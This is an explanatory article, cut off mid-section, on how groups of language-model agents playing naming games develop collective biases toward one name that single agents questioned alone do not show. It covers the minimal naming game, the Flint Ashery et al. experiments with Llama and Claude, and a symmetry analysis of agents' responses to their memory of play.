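# Collective biases in populations of language models that single agents do not show

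## What is a collective bias, and how can a naming game reveal one?

A collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one of several equally good options more often than chance would produce. Researchers have recently looked for such biases in groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When copies of one model exchange answers and adapt to each other, the group may favour an option even though a single copy, questioned alone, shows no measurable preference for it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported this effect in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* and argued that tests for bias, which have mostly examined models one at a time, should also cover groups.

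The experiments used a naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a short list. They earn points only if they pick the same name. Every matching name earns the same points, so if group after group settles on the same one, something other than the rewards must be the cause.

### How a language-model agent picks a name

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. It does so in two steps: it computes a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. For a naming game, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, keep only the scores of the permitted names and apply the usual formula:

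P(i) = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

Here P(i) is the probability of name i, wᵢ is its score, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the scores of two names differ by 1, the model gives the higher-scoring name 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Names with equal scores are equally likely at any temperature, but a difference in scores affects the choice more as the temperature drops. The strength of any measured preference therefore depends on the temperature.

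Both of these studies fixed the temperature at 0.5. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. They gave a small Llama model from Meta a list of words and asked it whether to accept a proposed word. When the word was already on the list, the model said yes nearly every time at a temperature of 0.05, but only about 55% of the time at 2.0.

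An "agent" in these experiments is a model plus a prompt that holds the agent's recent history. The prompt used by Flint Ashery and colleagues contains the rules (100 points for a match, a loss of 50 for a mismatch), a list of what the agent and its partners chose in recent rounds, and a request for the next choice. It does not mention a wider group. The model itself stays the same throughout the game, so anything an agent learns is held in its prompt, and two agents with identical prompts have the same probability of making each choice.

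The agent's memory state is the record of recent rounds in its prompt. With two names, each round has four possible outcomes (two choices for the agent, two for its partner), so an agent that remembers up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states, including the empty one. The agent's policy is a table of its probability of choosing each name in each state, and it fully describes the agent for the purposes of the game.

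### Conventions and broken symmetry

A convention is a shared choice among options that are equally good provided everyone picks the same one. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as all drivers use the same side. Greetings and most words are also conventions.

Two options are symmetrical if swapping their labels changes nothing that matters. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, contrast this with a choice that is biased from the start because one option has a special status, such as being the status quo. A group that starts with two symmetrical names and ends with everyone using the same one has gone through symmetry breaking.

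A name can win even if no agent preferred it. A simple model without any language models shows that chance alone can produce a winner.

### The minimal naming game

In 2006, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues simplified an earlier game by Luc Steels to a few rules in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. A population of agents has to agree on a word for one object. Each agent keeps a list of words, which starts empty. At each step, two agents are chosen at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.

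1. The speaker says a word drawn at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a new word and keeps it.
2. If the hearer already has that word, the step is a success, and both agents delete every other word from their lists.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, the step is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

The game has no referee and no score for a word's past success. The table below shows one possible game with four agents and two invented words, "tib" and "lom". The last four columns show each agent's list after each step.

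| Step | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | tib (new) | failure | tib | tib | empty | empty |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | lom (new) | failure | tib | tib | lom | lom |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | tib | failure | tib | tib | lom, tib | lom |
| 4 | 3 → 4 | tib | failure | tib | tib | lom, tib | lom, tib |
| 5 | 1 → 4 | tib | success | tib | tib | lom, tib | tib |
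| 6 | 2 → 3 | tib | success | tib | tib | tib | tib |

After step 2 the group is split evenly. At step 4, agent 3 has both words and picks one at random. If it had picked "lom", agent 4 would have recognised the word, both would have kept only "lom", and the group would have been evenly split again. If agents 1 and 2 swapped roles with agents 3 and 4 from step 3 onwards, the sequence would be exactly as probable as the one in the table, but it would end with everyone saying "lom".

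Baronchelli and colleagues prove that the group always ends up agreeing on one word. From any position, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave the whole group with only that word. For four agents, this takes six steps. Such a streak has a small but nonzero probability p, so the chance that the group still disagrees after k such opportunities is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. Larger groups take longer. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes how N agents first invent about N/2 different words, then spread them through failed games, and finally drop all but one rather abruptly.

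Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, ran the game many times with 1,000 agents and found that words invented early won much more often than later ones, even though the words differed only in when they were invented.

Once only two words remain, the word with more users tends to keep its lead. *The Naming Game on the complete graph* (Foxall, 2017) proves that the time the group then needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size. If agents remembered only the last word they had heard, the majority would shift back and forth, and the time would grow in proportion to the group's size. In the naming game, a lead lasts because agents keep both words for a while and drop one only after a success. A small push near the start can therefore determine which word the group adopts.

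Most experiments with language models keep the random pairing but change much of the rest. Both agents choose at the same time from a fixed pool of W names. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses W = 2. Each agent has a record of the last H rounds instead of a word list, and no rule requires it to drop a name after a success or adopt one after a failure. How an agent uses its record depends on the model, so experimenters have to measure it.

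### A fixed preference for one word

The minimal game can also show what a real preference would do. In the version with two words, A and B, we can make an agent that has both on its list say A with probability p instead of the original 1/2. An agent with one word still says that word. The preference is fixed, meaning that p never depends on the agent's history.

Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated this version 10,000 times with 24 agents, varying p in steps of 0.05. They report that even a small bias led the agents to agree on the favoured word, and that they agreed sooner when the bias was larger. The smallest bias at this step size is 55:45, which most people would not notice in a few answers.

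They call the result inevitable, which is probably too strong for a group of 24. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, had studied the same fixed preference in a variant where only the hearer deletes words after a success. Averaging over twenty runs, they found that the winner switched from B to A around p = 0.5, and that the switch became sharper as the group grew. A slight preference therefore makes a word more likely to win, but the word still loses some runs in a small group and almost none in a very large one.

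In the equations for very large groups, the favoured word's advantage comes from a shift in the balance point between the two outcomes. When p is 0.5, a third of the agents at that point hold only A, a third only B and a third both. When p is 0.55, about 27% hold only A and 40% only B, so A can start well behind and still win.

### Telling a biased group from a lucky one

An individual bias is a single agent's preference for one of several equivalent names before it has any history of play. Experimenters measure it with the empty-memory test, in which they ask an agent to choose a name many times, each time with an empty memory. A collective bias is a tendency for groups to agree on one name more often than on an equivalent one across repeated runs. These runs use the same model, prompt, group size and memory length, and differ only in their random draws. The name that wins more often is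 the strong name, and its rival is the weak name.

Flint and colleagues word the second definition more narrowly, as the additional imbalance that interaction produces, but they plot the share of runs that end on each name. That share is the natural thing to measure first, but working out how much of it interaction added takes more than subtracting one percentage from another, because a large group in the fixed-preference game can turn 55% into nearly 100% without any change in an agent's preference.

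One group agreeing on a name is not enough to show a collective bias. Suppose 24 agents play with the names A and B, and all 24 end up saying A. This is one observation rather than 24, because the agents copied each other. A group with no preference would also have ended up agreeing on one of the names. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) uses the genetics term "drift" for this movement towards one name through random sampling alone, and treats it as the baseline that anyone claiming a real preference has to argue against.

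Repeating the experiment with 40 new groups can test for a collective bias. If 21 groups settle on A and 19 on B, there is no sign of one, even though every group has reached agreement. A split of 34 to 6 would be a sign of one, because 40 fair coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 120,000 attempts. The sample size is the number of runs, so putting 2,400 agents into one group would still yield one observation.

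Next, suppose that in the empty-memory test a single agent is asked 1,000 times and answers A 507 times and B 493 times. A neutral agent would typically produce a split like this. Together with the 34 runs out of 40, the result is puzzling because the group is skewed but its agents have no detectable skew. If the agent had answered A 600 times, the group result would be much less surprising, since the group could be amplifying a preference its agents already had.

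However, a test that detects no skew does not rule out a small one. If 507 of 1,000 answers are A, the true probability of A could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 54%. Ten thousand answers would narrow that range to about two percentage points, but no finite number would eliminate it. The test also doesn't measure what the agent does once it has a history, which it has in every round after the first.

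Researchers have four candidate explanations for such a skew. The first is that each agent starts with a preference for one name that is too slight for the test to detect, and repeated interaction amplifies it. The second is that agents start neutral but respond unevenly to their memories, for example by returning to A after a mixed record more readily than they return to B after the mirror-image record. The third is path dependence, in which the first few encounters settle each run, so a skew across a modest number of runs could come from luck or from openings that the runs happen to share. The fourth is that the skew is an artefact of the prompt or the measurement, caused by the wording of the instructions, the labels chosen as names or the way experimenters test for neutrality.

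## What did the first experiments with language models find?

Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 copies of the same language model play a naming game. Groups of each of the four models they tried agreed on a name, and some names won much more often than others. For some sets of names, the models showed no preference in the empty-memory test that could account for this.

### What each agent saw

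The rewards (100 points for a match, a loss of 50 for a mismatch) are the same for every name. Suppose the names are Q and M, and an agent's partner picks M with probability m. Choosing M then earns 100m − 50(1 − m) = 150m − 50 points on average, while choosing Q earns 100 − 150m. M earns more only when m is above one half, so an agent trying to maximise its points should pick whichever name its partner is more likely to pick.

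The prompt described a partnership game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and instructed the model to recommend a value for Player 1. The model answered as an outside adviser, and the program used its recommendation as the move. The record of play covered the agent's last five rounds. It also included a running score, because the researchers did not trust the models' arithmetic. The prompt did not mention the wider group, so the agent had no information that "Player 2" was usually a new partner. The program shuffled the list of names for every agent at every turn so that being listed first would not favor any one name.

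The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but also to give its answer before its reasons, and replies were limited to six tokens, enough for little more than the name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) explain in the study's preprint, *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations*, that reasoning written out first might express a model's biases and influence its choice. The results therefore come from immediate answers, and a model that reasons before replying might play differently.

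To check that the models understood the game, the researchers replayed about 100 interactions per model and asked questions about the rules, the history and the scores. The models nearly always answered more than 80% of each type of question correctly, although Llama-2 was often wrong about how many times it had played a name. The preprint reports that, despite understanding the rules, agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to inflict one on the partner.

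### The four models

Three of the four models came from Meta: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The fourth was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiments did not test how different models interact.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from its new research unit, in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Anthropic retired the Claude version used in the experiment on 28 October 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to retired models fail, so nobody can now repeat that part of the experiment through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's newer models also do not accept a custom temperature, so researchers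 cannot run them at the original setting of 0.5.

Flint and colleagues later found skewed outcomes in groups of GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which come from three other companies, so the effect is not limited to the original four models.

### Ten letters

In the main experiment, agents chose from ten letters. Two agents picking at random would match one time in ten, and pairs rarely matched at first. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly became dominant.

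With three of the four models, the group agreed on a letter by about population round 15, while Llama-2 took longer. A population round is as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, so 15 rounds were about 360 interactions, or 30 turns per agent. In further tests with Llama-3, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of population rounds.

The success rate rose much as it does in the minimal naming game, where every word in a fixed pool has the same chance of winning. But with the language models, some letters won far more often than others, although different runs of the same model could end on different letters. The letters that won most often varied from model to model.

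The researchers then used the empty-memory test to check whether single agents already had these preferences. They collected between 4,500 and 15,000 answers from each model and calculated a p-value, the probability that a neutral agent would give answers at least as uneven as those observed. They called a model biased if its p-value was below 0.05.

Llama-2 (p = 0.100) and Claude (p = 0.410) passed. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 failed clearly, with p-values of about 0.001 or less, so their agents preferred some letters before they had played. If their groups amplified those preferences, that could explain part of the skew, but not all of it, because Flint Ashery and colleagues report that groups also favoured some letters that single agents had seemed less likely to pick at the start.

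The evidence from Llama-2 and Claude in this experiment is therefore cleaner, but there is little of it. The researchers ran only 20 groups of Llama-2 and 27 of Claude, and the outcomes were spread over ten letters.

The ten-letter pool did not include "A". When the researchers gave Llama-3 agents the whole alphabet, single agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked "A" across 480 answers. The researchers then ran 20 groups, which also consistently settled on "A". This is ordinary individual bias, since the result could have been predicted by questioning one agent.

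### Two letters

With ten letters, it is hard to trace where a skew comes from. Each round has 100 possible outcomes, so a full five-round memory can take ten billion forms, compared with only 1,024 when there are two letters. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with just Q and M, running 40 groups of each model. The table compares the answers of single agents with no history to the groups' final choices.

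| Model | Single agent: M | Single agent: Q | p-value | Groups ending on M | Groups ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2,435 | 2,565 | 0.068 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5,079 | 4,921 | 0.116 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 | 4,984 | 0.757 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama-2 | 5,010 | 4,990 | 0.849 | 36 | 4 |

For Llama-2, the preprint lists 4,090 answers of Q, almost certainly a misprint for 4,990. The stated sample is 10,000 answers, and a split of 5,010 to 4,990 gives the stated p-value of 0.849. With a split of 5,010 to 4,090, Llama-2 would have shown a strong preference for M and failed the test.

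All four models passed the empty-memory test this time, but M was the strong name in each. If Q and M had been equally likely to win, all 40 groups would agree on the same letter about once in 550 billion attempts, and a split as uneven as Llama-2's would occur about once in five million. Claude's result is much weaker, since fair coin tosses would produce a split of 26 to 14 or more uneven about one time in twelve. It would not count as a bias by the 5% standard that the researchers applied to single agents.

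The most surprising result came from Llama-3, whose single agents picked M slightly less than half the time (48.7%) but whose groups all ended on M. If the groups had only amplified the single agents' slight preference for Q, they would have ended on Q. That preference may be due to chance, since the true share of M could plausibly be anywhere from about 47.3% to 50.1%. Still, any preference for M before play would have to be extremely small to fit these answers.

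The researchers concluded that a collective bias can arise from repeated interaction among agents that seem neutral when tested alone. Llama-3.1 agents' choices, for example, were still balanced overall at their second interaction but leaned towards M by the third. In Quadir's press release for the university, Baronchelli said that bias "can emerge between agents—just from their interactions".

That description is easy to misread. The model stays the same throughout, so any preference that appears after a few rounds must already be present in how it responds to particular histories, which the empty-memory test does not cover. The paper more carefully describes the bias as "not easily deducible" from studying isolated agents.

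### Other names

The researchers tried three more pairs of names with Llama-3, again running 40 groups for each pair. X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in every group, but F beat J in only 24.

Flint Ashery and colleagues count all of these as collective biases, but 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 more than a quarter of the time. The groups clearly favored X and Alice, but the study gives empty-memory counts only for Q and M, so single agents might already have preferred X or Alice, as they did "A" in the full alphabet.

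A further test addressed this problem by using meaningless names. The researchers generated random six-character strings of digits and upper-case and lower-case letters. Such strings are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data or to have any associations for it. The researchers kept a pair only if a Llama-3 agent with an empty memory was almost perfectly neutral between the two strings, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of less than 0.005 from an even split. This distance is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For two names, the limit means that the more likely one has a probability of at most about 50.7%.

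They ran 20 groups for each pair with the original prompt. They also tested random strings with two rewritten prompts, one written as a story and the other as a list of bullet points. Groups showed a collective bias in all these variations, so the effect is unlikely to depend on familiar letters or on one wording. The screening still allows a preference of up to 0.7 percentage points, so it does not rule out that groups amplify a tiny initial preference.

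All these tests used models that had been through fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. To find out whether fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers examined a version of Llama-3.1 without it. This version's probability of choosing one of two random strings was 50.6% with an empty memory and 63% after one round of play, averaged over the possible outcomes. A model can therefore start out nearly neutral and become skewed once it has a history, even without fine-tuning. However, the researchers measured only the model's choice probabilities and did not have a group play the game.

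### Replacing an established name

The researchers also tested how stable a group's agreement on a name was. They started groups in full agreement on either Q or M, then added committed agents that always gave the other name. The more committed agents it took to convert the group, the more stable the original agreement was.

In both Llama models, the strong name, M, was harder to replace than Q. In a group of 48 Llama-3 agents, one committed agent could replace Q, but replacing M took six. In a group of 24 Llama-2 agents, replacing Q took 11 committed agents and replacing M took 16, or two thirds of the group. In Claude, five committed agents out of 24 could replace either name, which fits the earlier result that Claude's groups showed no clear preference.

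When the researchers filled every Llama-3.1 agent's memory with Q alone, the group switched to M straight away, without any committed agents. Llama-3.1 groups that started on M stayed there, with minor fluctuations, and it took ten committed agents out of 24 to move them. Groups of the other three models stayed on whichever name they started with unless committed agents intervened.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe M as having a larger basin of attraction, meaning that a group ends up on M from a wider range of starting conditions. A group of Llama-3.1 agents ends up on M even when all of them start out agreeing on Q.

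The cause of the switch must lie in how Llama-3.1 responds to its record of play, including any influence the prompt has on that response. A preference that exists only before play begins cannot have caused the switch, because no agent in these groups had an empty memory. Lucky early encounters cannot explain it either, because every agent started with a record that favoured Q. This argument does not show that the same cause produced the skew in the other models.

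Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) later cited the switch, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, as evidence against critics' suspicion that the models were reproducing outcomes from their training data.

### Comparison with people

The researchers saw two similarities between their groups and groups of people in earlier laboratory experiments. People playing naming games also arrived at shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn an established name once it was large enough. In one of those experiments, the minority had to make up about 25% of the group. For the language models, the required share ranged from zero to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

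They describe collective bias as one of "what appear to be LLM-specific phenomena" and call for further tests with people. If such tests confirm that language models differ from people in this way, they argue, researchers will have to take more care when they use the models to simulate human societies.

This claim is rightly tentative, because the study included no human players. It compared the language models with the minimal naming game, which produces no favourite unless the agents have a built-in preference. People may not behave like those simple agents. Like the language models, they might choose evenly between two names at first and then respond unevenly to what happens in play.

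A proper comparison with people would have to measure, as was done for the models, both the choices of many individuals with no history of play and the outcomes of many separate groups using the same names. Forty groups of 24, as in the experiment with Q and M, would require 960 participants for a single pair of names.

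## How can agents that start neutral end up favouring one name?

Agents that first pick two names equally often can come to favour one if they respond unevenly to what happens in play. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama-3.1 with the names Q and M, where all 40 groups settled on M. They measured how often an agent picked M on each of its first three turns, given the records of play it was likely to have by then. The agent's choices were close to even on the first two turns, but it clearly preferred M on the third.

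### The first three choices

With an empty memory, the agent picks M 50.8% of the time, which the researchers' test could not tell apart from an even split.

By its second turn, the agent has a record of one round. A round can be written as two letters, the agent's choice and then its partner's, so QM means that the agent played Q and its partner played M.

| Record | Chance of picking M next |
|---|---|
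| QQ | 0.3% |
| MM | 99.0% |
| QM | 95.1% |
| MQ | 0.5% |

The agent repeats a name that has just matched 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switches 97.3% of the time. The average of the four rows is 48.7%, so there is still no sign of a preference for M. This average counts the four records as equally likely. Weighting them by the measured first choices (50.8% M) gives 49.5%, which is also just under half. (The journal version prints the 95.1% as 9.5%, a misprint that would not give the stated average.)

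By the third turn there are sixteen possible records. Only eight are possible for an agent that always repeats after a match and switches after a mismatch, and these eight should cover about 98% of cases.

| First round | Second round | Chance of picking M next |
|---|---|---|
| QM | MQ | 54.9% |
| MQ | QM | 84.8% |
| QM | MM | 100.0% |
| MQ | QQ | 0.4% |
| QQ | QM | 93.6% |
| MM | MQ | 15.9% |
| MM | MM | 99.9% |
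| QQ | QQ | 1.1% |

The unweighted average is now 56.3%, much too far from 50% to be sampling error. Weighting the eight records by how often they should occur makes little difference (55.8%).

Flint Ashery and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of the preference in a real group. Because agents are paired at random, some play more often than others, and an agent on its third turn may meet a partner that has played more rounds. More experienced agents are more likely to pick M, so the newer agent sees its partners play M more often.

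### Swapping the labels

An agent with no preference between Q and M has to treat them alike in every record, not only in an empty one. If we swap the two letters throughout its record, its probabilities should swap too:

P(M | record) = P(Q | record with Q and M swapped)

Swapping the letters doesn't change an empty record, so in that case the condition only requires a 50:50 choice. The empty-memory test covers only this case. An agent that remembers up to five rounds has 1,364 other memory states, which form 682 mirror-image pairs, and each pair has its own condition.

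If an agent met all of these conditions, groups of identical copies of it could not have a collective bias. Any run that ended on M would be exactly as likely as the same run with the letters swapped, which would end on Q. So if groups of identical agents reliably favour M, and the program that pairs them ignores the names, the agents must fail at least one of the conditions.

Llama-3.1 fails several of the symmetry tests in the table, which pairs each record with its mirror image. The last column is the percentage of times the agent picks M after the record on the left, minus the percentage of times it picks Q after the mirror image.

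| Record | Picks M | Mirror image | Picks Q | Advantage for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM | 95.1% | MQ | 99.5% | −4.4 |
| MM | 99.0% | QQ | 99.7% | −0.7 |
| MQ, QM | 84.8% | QM, MQ | 45.1% | +39.7 |
| QQ, QM | 93.6% | MM, MQ | 84.1% | +9.5 |
| MM, MM | 99.9% | QQ, QQ | 98.9% | +1.0 |
| QM, MM | 100.0% | MQ, QQ | 99.6% | +0.4 |

The small differences favour Q after one round, but all four favour M after two. These four differences add up to 50.6 points, which divided by the eight records gives the 6.3 points by which M's average exceeds one half. Nearly four fifths of the total comes from one pair, the record "MQ, QM" and its mirror image.

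Both records in that pair contain the same two mismatches, in opposite orders. An agent could reasonably respond to the order, for example by giving more weight to its latest partner. A neutral agent that did so would pick M after MQ then QM as often as it picked Q after QM then MQ. Llama-3.1 picks M 84.8% of the time when the latest partner played M and 54.9% of the time when the latest partner played Q. The midpoint is about 70%, so the order moves the choice by about 15 points in either direction. The 20-point gap between the midpoint and 50% is a preference for M itself.

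The next largest gap occurs when an agent has matched once and then failed. It then gives up Q 93.6% of the time but M only 84.1% of the time.

For comparison, a rule called fictitious play is neutral between names because it only counts how often partners chose each one. A player following it expects partners to keep choosing each name as often as they did in its record, so it favours the name they chose most, which has the highest expected payoff. After the two mismatches, in either order, partners have played each name once, so the rule gives each name a 50% chance.

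In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested fictitious play on agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose from ten letters. It predicted the agents' choices better than a rule based on their own past payoffs. The agents may still have favoured some letters, because a rule can predict most choices well and miss a difference between letters in the few records where the choice is close. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert checked for favourite letters only in agents without any history, and found none in 2,000 answers.

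### How the difference grows

With only two names, an agent that repeats its name after a match and switches after a mismatch is copying its last partner. If every agent always did this, two agents that matched would keep their name and two that mismatched would trade names. The number of agents about to say M would therefore never change, so a group split 12 to 12 would stay that way.

A group of such agents can only reach agreement if some of them depart from copying, so the direction of these departures matters a great deal. When the record holds one round, departures are rare and slightly favour Q. When it holds two rounds, they favour M. Averaged over the eight two-round records, an agent picks M 9.0% of the time when copying would give Q, and picks Q 2.7% of the time when copying would give M.

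A single encounter shows the effect. Suppose two agents meet after one mismatch each, one with the record QM and the other with MQ. Each copies its previous partner, so the first plays M, the second plays Q, and they fail to match again. They now have mirror-image records: QM, MQ and MQ, QM. If both kept copying, exactly one of them would pick M next. With Llama-3.1's probabilities, the expected number picking M is 0.549 + 0.848, or about 1.4.

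Copying then preserves the gain, because whoever meets these agents next is more likely to see M and pass it on. The gain also means that agents tend to have more matches on M than on Q on record. When everyone picks M half the time, a pair has a 25% chance of matching on M and the same chance of matching on Q. When everyone picks M 56.3% of the time, the chances are 32% and 19%. After a later mismatch, an agent that has matched on M stays with M 15.9% of the time, whereas an agent that has matched on Q stays with Q only 6.4% of the time. More use of M therefore leads to more matches on M, which make agents more likely to keep using it. Flint Ashery and colleagues say this reinforcement is how the group arrives at M.

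These figures cover only the start of a game. Agents later build up records of five rounds, and how they respond to those longer records determines whether M's early lead becomes a consensus.

### Could it be a weak starting preference?

A simpler explanation is that every agent has a slight, constant preference for M, too small for the empty-memory test to detect, and that interaction amplifies it. Something like this can happen. Groups of Llama-3 agents settled on "A" when single agents already preferred it, and Tanaka shows mathematically that a slight, constant bias in what agents say can decide the outcome in a large enough group.

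The clearest evidence in the original experiments that amplification is not the whole explanation comes from Llama-3, whose single agents leaned slightly towards Q while all 40 groups ended on M. Each group would need about a 93% chance of choosing M for there to be even a 5% chance of all 40 doing so. The single agents' answers plausibly allow a true starting share for M of at most 50.1%. A fixed preference that small would give a group of 24 close to a 50% chance of choosing M, because the luck of the first few encounters would matter far more.

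The evidence from Llama-3.1 is less direct, since its single agents did lean very slightly towards M. But a constant preference for M should be visible on every turn, and the average probability of choosing M on the second turn is below one half. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that anyone predicting the winner from the second-turn probabilities would wrongly pick Q. That average is within sampling error of an even split, so it is weaker evidence than the Llama-3 result. The spontaneous switch from Q to M is harder to explain by a fixed preference, because in the naming game with a fixed preference, a group that already agrees on Q stays there.

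Flint and colleagues ran a broader test with eleven pairs of words and four models, using 1,000 runs of 24 agents for each combination. They also calculated starting preferences from the models' scores instead of counting sampled answers, so they could not miss a preference for lack of data. The groups sometimes amplified the starting preference, but they could also reverse it. Single agents of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while their groups favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same starting preference, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his".

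The researchers compared these outcomes with the predictions of a naming game in which agents have a fixed preference. Groups of Phi-4 agents fitted the predictions best, but still departed strongly from them for five of the eleven pairs.

The same agents can also settle on a different name depending on which of them can meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reports simulations with 100,000 agents based on GPT-4o. "She" won every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won every run when each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours. The agents' starting preference was identical in both cases, so it cannot have determined the winner on its own.

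Interaction amplifies something small in all of these groups. When a group goes against the starting preference, interaction must be amplifying a difference in how agents respond to their records. A slight starting preference may contribute in other cases, including Llama-3.1's choice of M.

### The model before instruction tuning

Llama-3.1 also treats labels unevenly without instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that chat models go through. With an empty memory, the untuned model picked Q over M 52.5% of the time, whereas groups of the tuned model settled on M. Because of this initial preference, Flint Ashery and colleagues could not test the untuned model on Q and M, and used the random strings XtmT2C and hsa1P6 instead.

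The increase from 50.6% to 63.0% after one round favoured hsa1P6. The reported average for the choice after two rounds is 59.2%, although the plain average of the sixteen listed probabilities is 62.7%. Both are well above 50%.

The untuned model reaches its preference differently. After one round, it is more likely to pick hsa1P6 whatever happened in that round, so it does not reliably copy its last partner. It repeats a match on hsa1P6 68.9% of the time, but a match on XtmT2C only 46.6% of the time. After two rounds, it favours hsa1P6 in 14 of the 16 possible records. This looks like a general preference for hsa1P6 that appears as soon as the prompt contains any history, whereas the tuned model's preference for M is concentrated in records with conflicting evidence. Instruction tuning may therefore affect the form of the asymmetry. Only one pair of strings was tested, so it is also unclear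 how often untuned models behave like this.

### Why does the model treat the names differently?

The measurements show where Llama-3.1 favours M, but not why two mismatches should make it favour M over Q. Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, offers some possible reasons. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three biases identified in earlier work: models favour labels that are frequent in the prompt, that appeared recently, or that were common in their training data.

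The first two biases cannot break the symmetry by themselves, since they would help Q and M equally in mirror-image records. A bias towards recent labels does fit the finding that Llama-3.1 picks M more often when its latest partner played M. A bias towards common labels could favour M, which is a much more common letter than Q in English, but it should also appear when the memory is empty, unless something in the record brings it out. Nor does it easily explain a preference between random strings, since neither string is likely to have been common in the training data.

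A model's preference between labels may depend on the text around them. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) takes this into account by measuring the preference with random words from the texts that the model is supposed to classify, then correcting for it. Earlier researchers had used an almost blank input such as "N/A". In a naming game, an agent's empty memory is a similarly blank input. The closest equivalent to the newer method would be to measure the agent's preference over many pairs of mirror-image records.

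That would measure the asymmetry more fully but would not reveal its cause. In their reply to critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute collective bias to interaction and the build-up of memory, and leave how models update their view of the game to future work. Since the weights of the Llama models are public, researchers could look for the cause by comparing a model's internal computations for two mirror-image records and finding where they first favour M.

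## Can the group's choice be predicted from a single agent?

The empty-memory test predicts a group's choice poorly because it covers only an agent's first turn. Researchers can still make a good prediction from one agent if they also measure how it responds to every other record of play it might have in memory. Flint and colleagues did this for eleven word pairs in a survey released in October 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026.

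### Eleven pairs of words

The survey covered Llama-3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Its word pairs were her/his, he/she, man/woman, husband/wife, straight/gay, Black/White, White/African, American/Mexican, old/young, short/tall and less/more. The words came from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for measuring stereotypes in language models.

The words carry social meaning, but they don't refer to anything in the game, so a group that settles on "Mexican" has only agreed on a label. This doesn't show how the model would treat Mexicans or Americans. Flint and colleagues suggest that an agent's initial preference may come from its training data, its later fine-tuning or the prompt, but they could not separate these influences.

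Groups sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had. Single Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o agents with an empty memory leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of these agents favoured "Mexican" more strongly.

Groups could also develop a preference that single agents did not show. Single agents of the same two models were neutral between "White" and "African" by the standard that the original study used for random strings, but their groups favoured "African".

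With "straight" and "gay", as noted earlier, groups of both models reversed their members' preference for "straight".

The naming game with a fixed preference can only amplify that preference. Flint and colleagues know of no standard version of the game in which neutral agents produce a favourite or a group overturns its members' preference.

Phi-4 groups came closest to the fixed-preference game. QwQ-32B agents started out nearly neutral on every pair, but their groups varied widely in how strongly they favoured one word. GPT-4o agents were also nearly neutral, and their groups showed only mild biases. Llama-3.1 groups were the most one-sided, settling on the same word in almost every run for most pairs.

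The winner could also differ between models, as it did with "her" and "his". An empty-memory test could not have predicted that difference, because it gives nearly the same result for all four models.

### Replacing the model with a table

An agent's choice depends only on its prompt, so researchers can measure each response once and reuse it. Flint and colleagues built a policy for each model and word pair in this way:

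1. They wrote one possible memory state into the game's usual prompt.
2. They read the model's scores for the two permitted words at the point where the answer begins, and converted these scores into probabilities.
3. They stored the probabilities and repeated the process for all 1,365 memory states.

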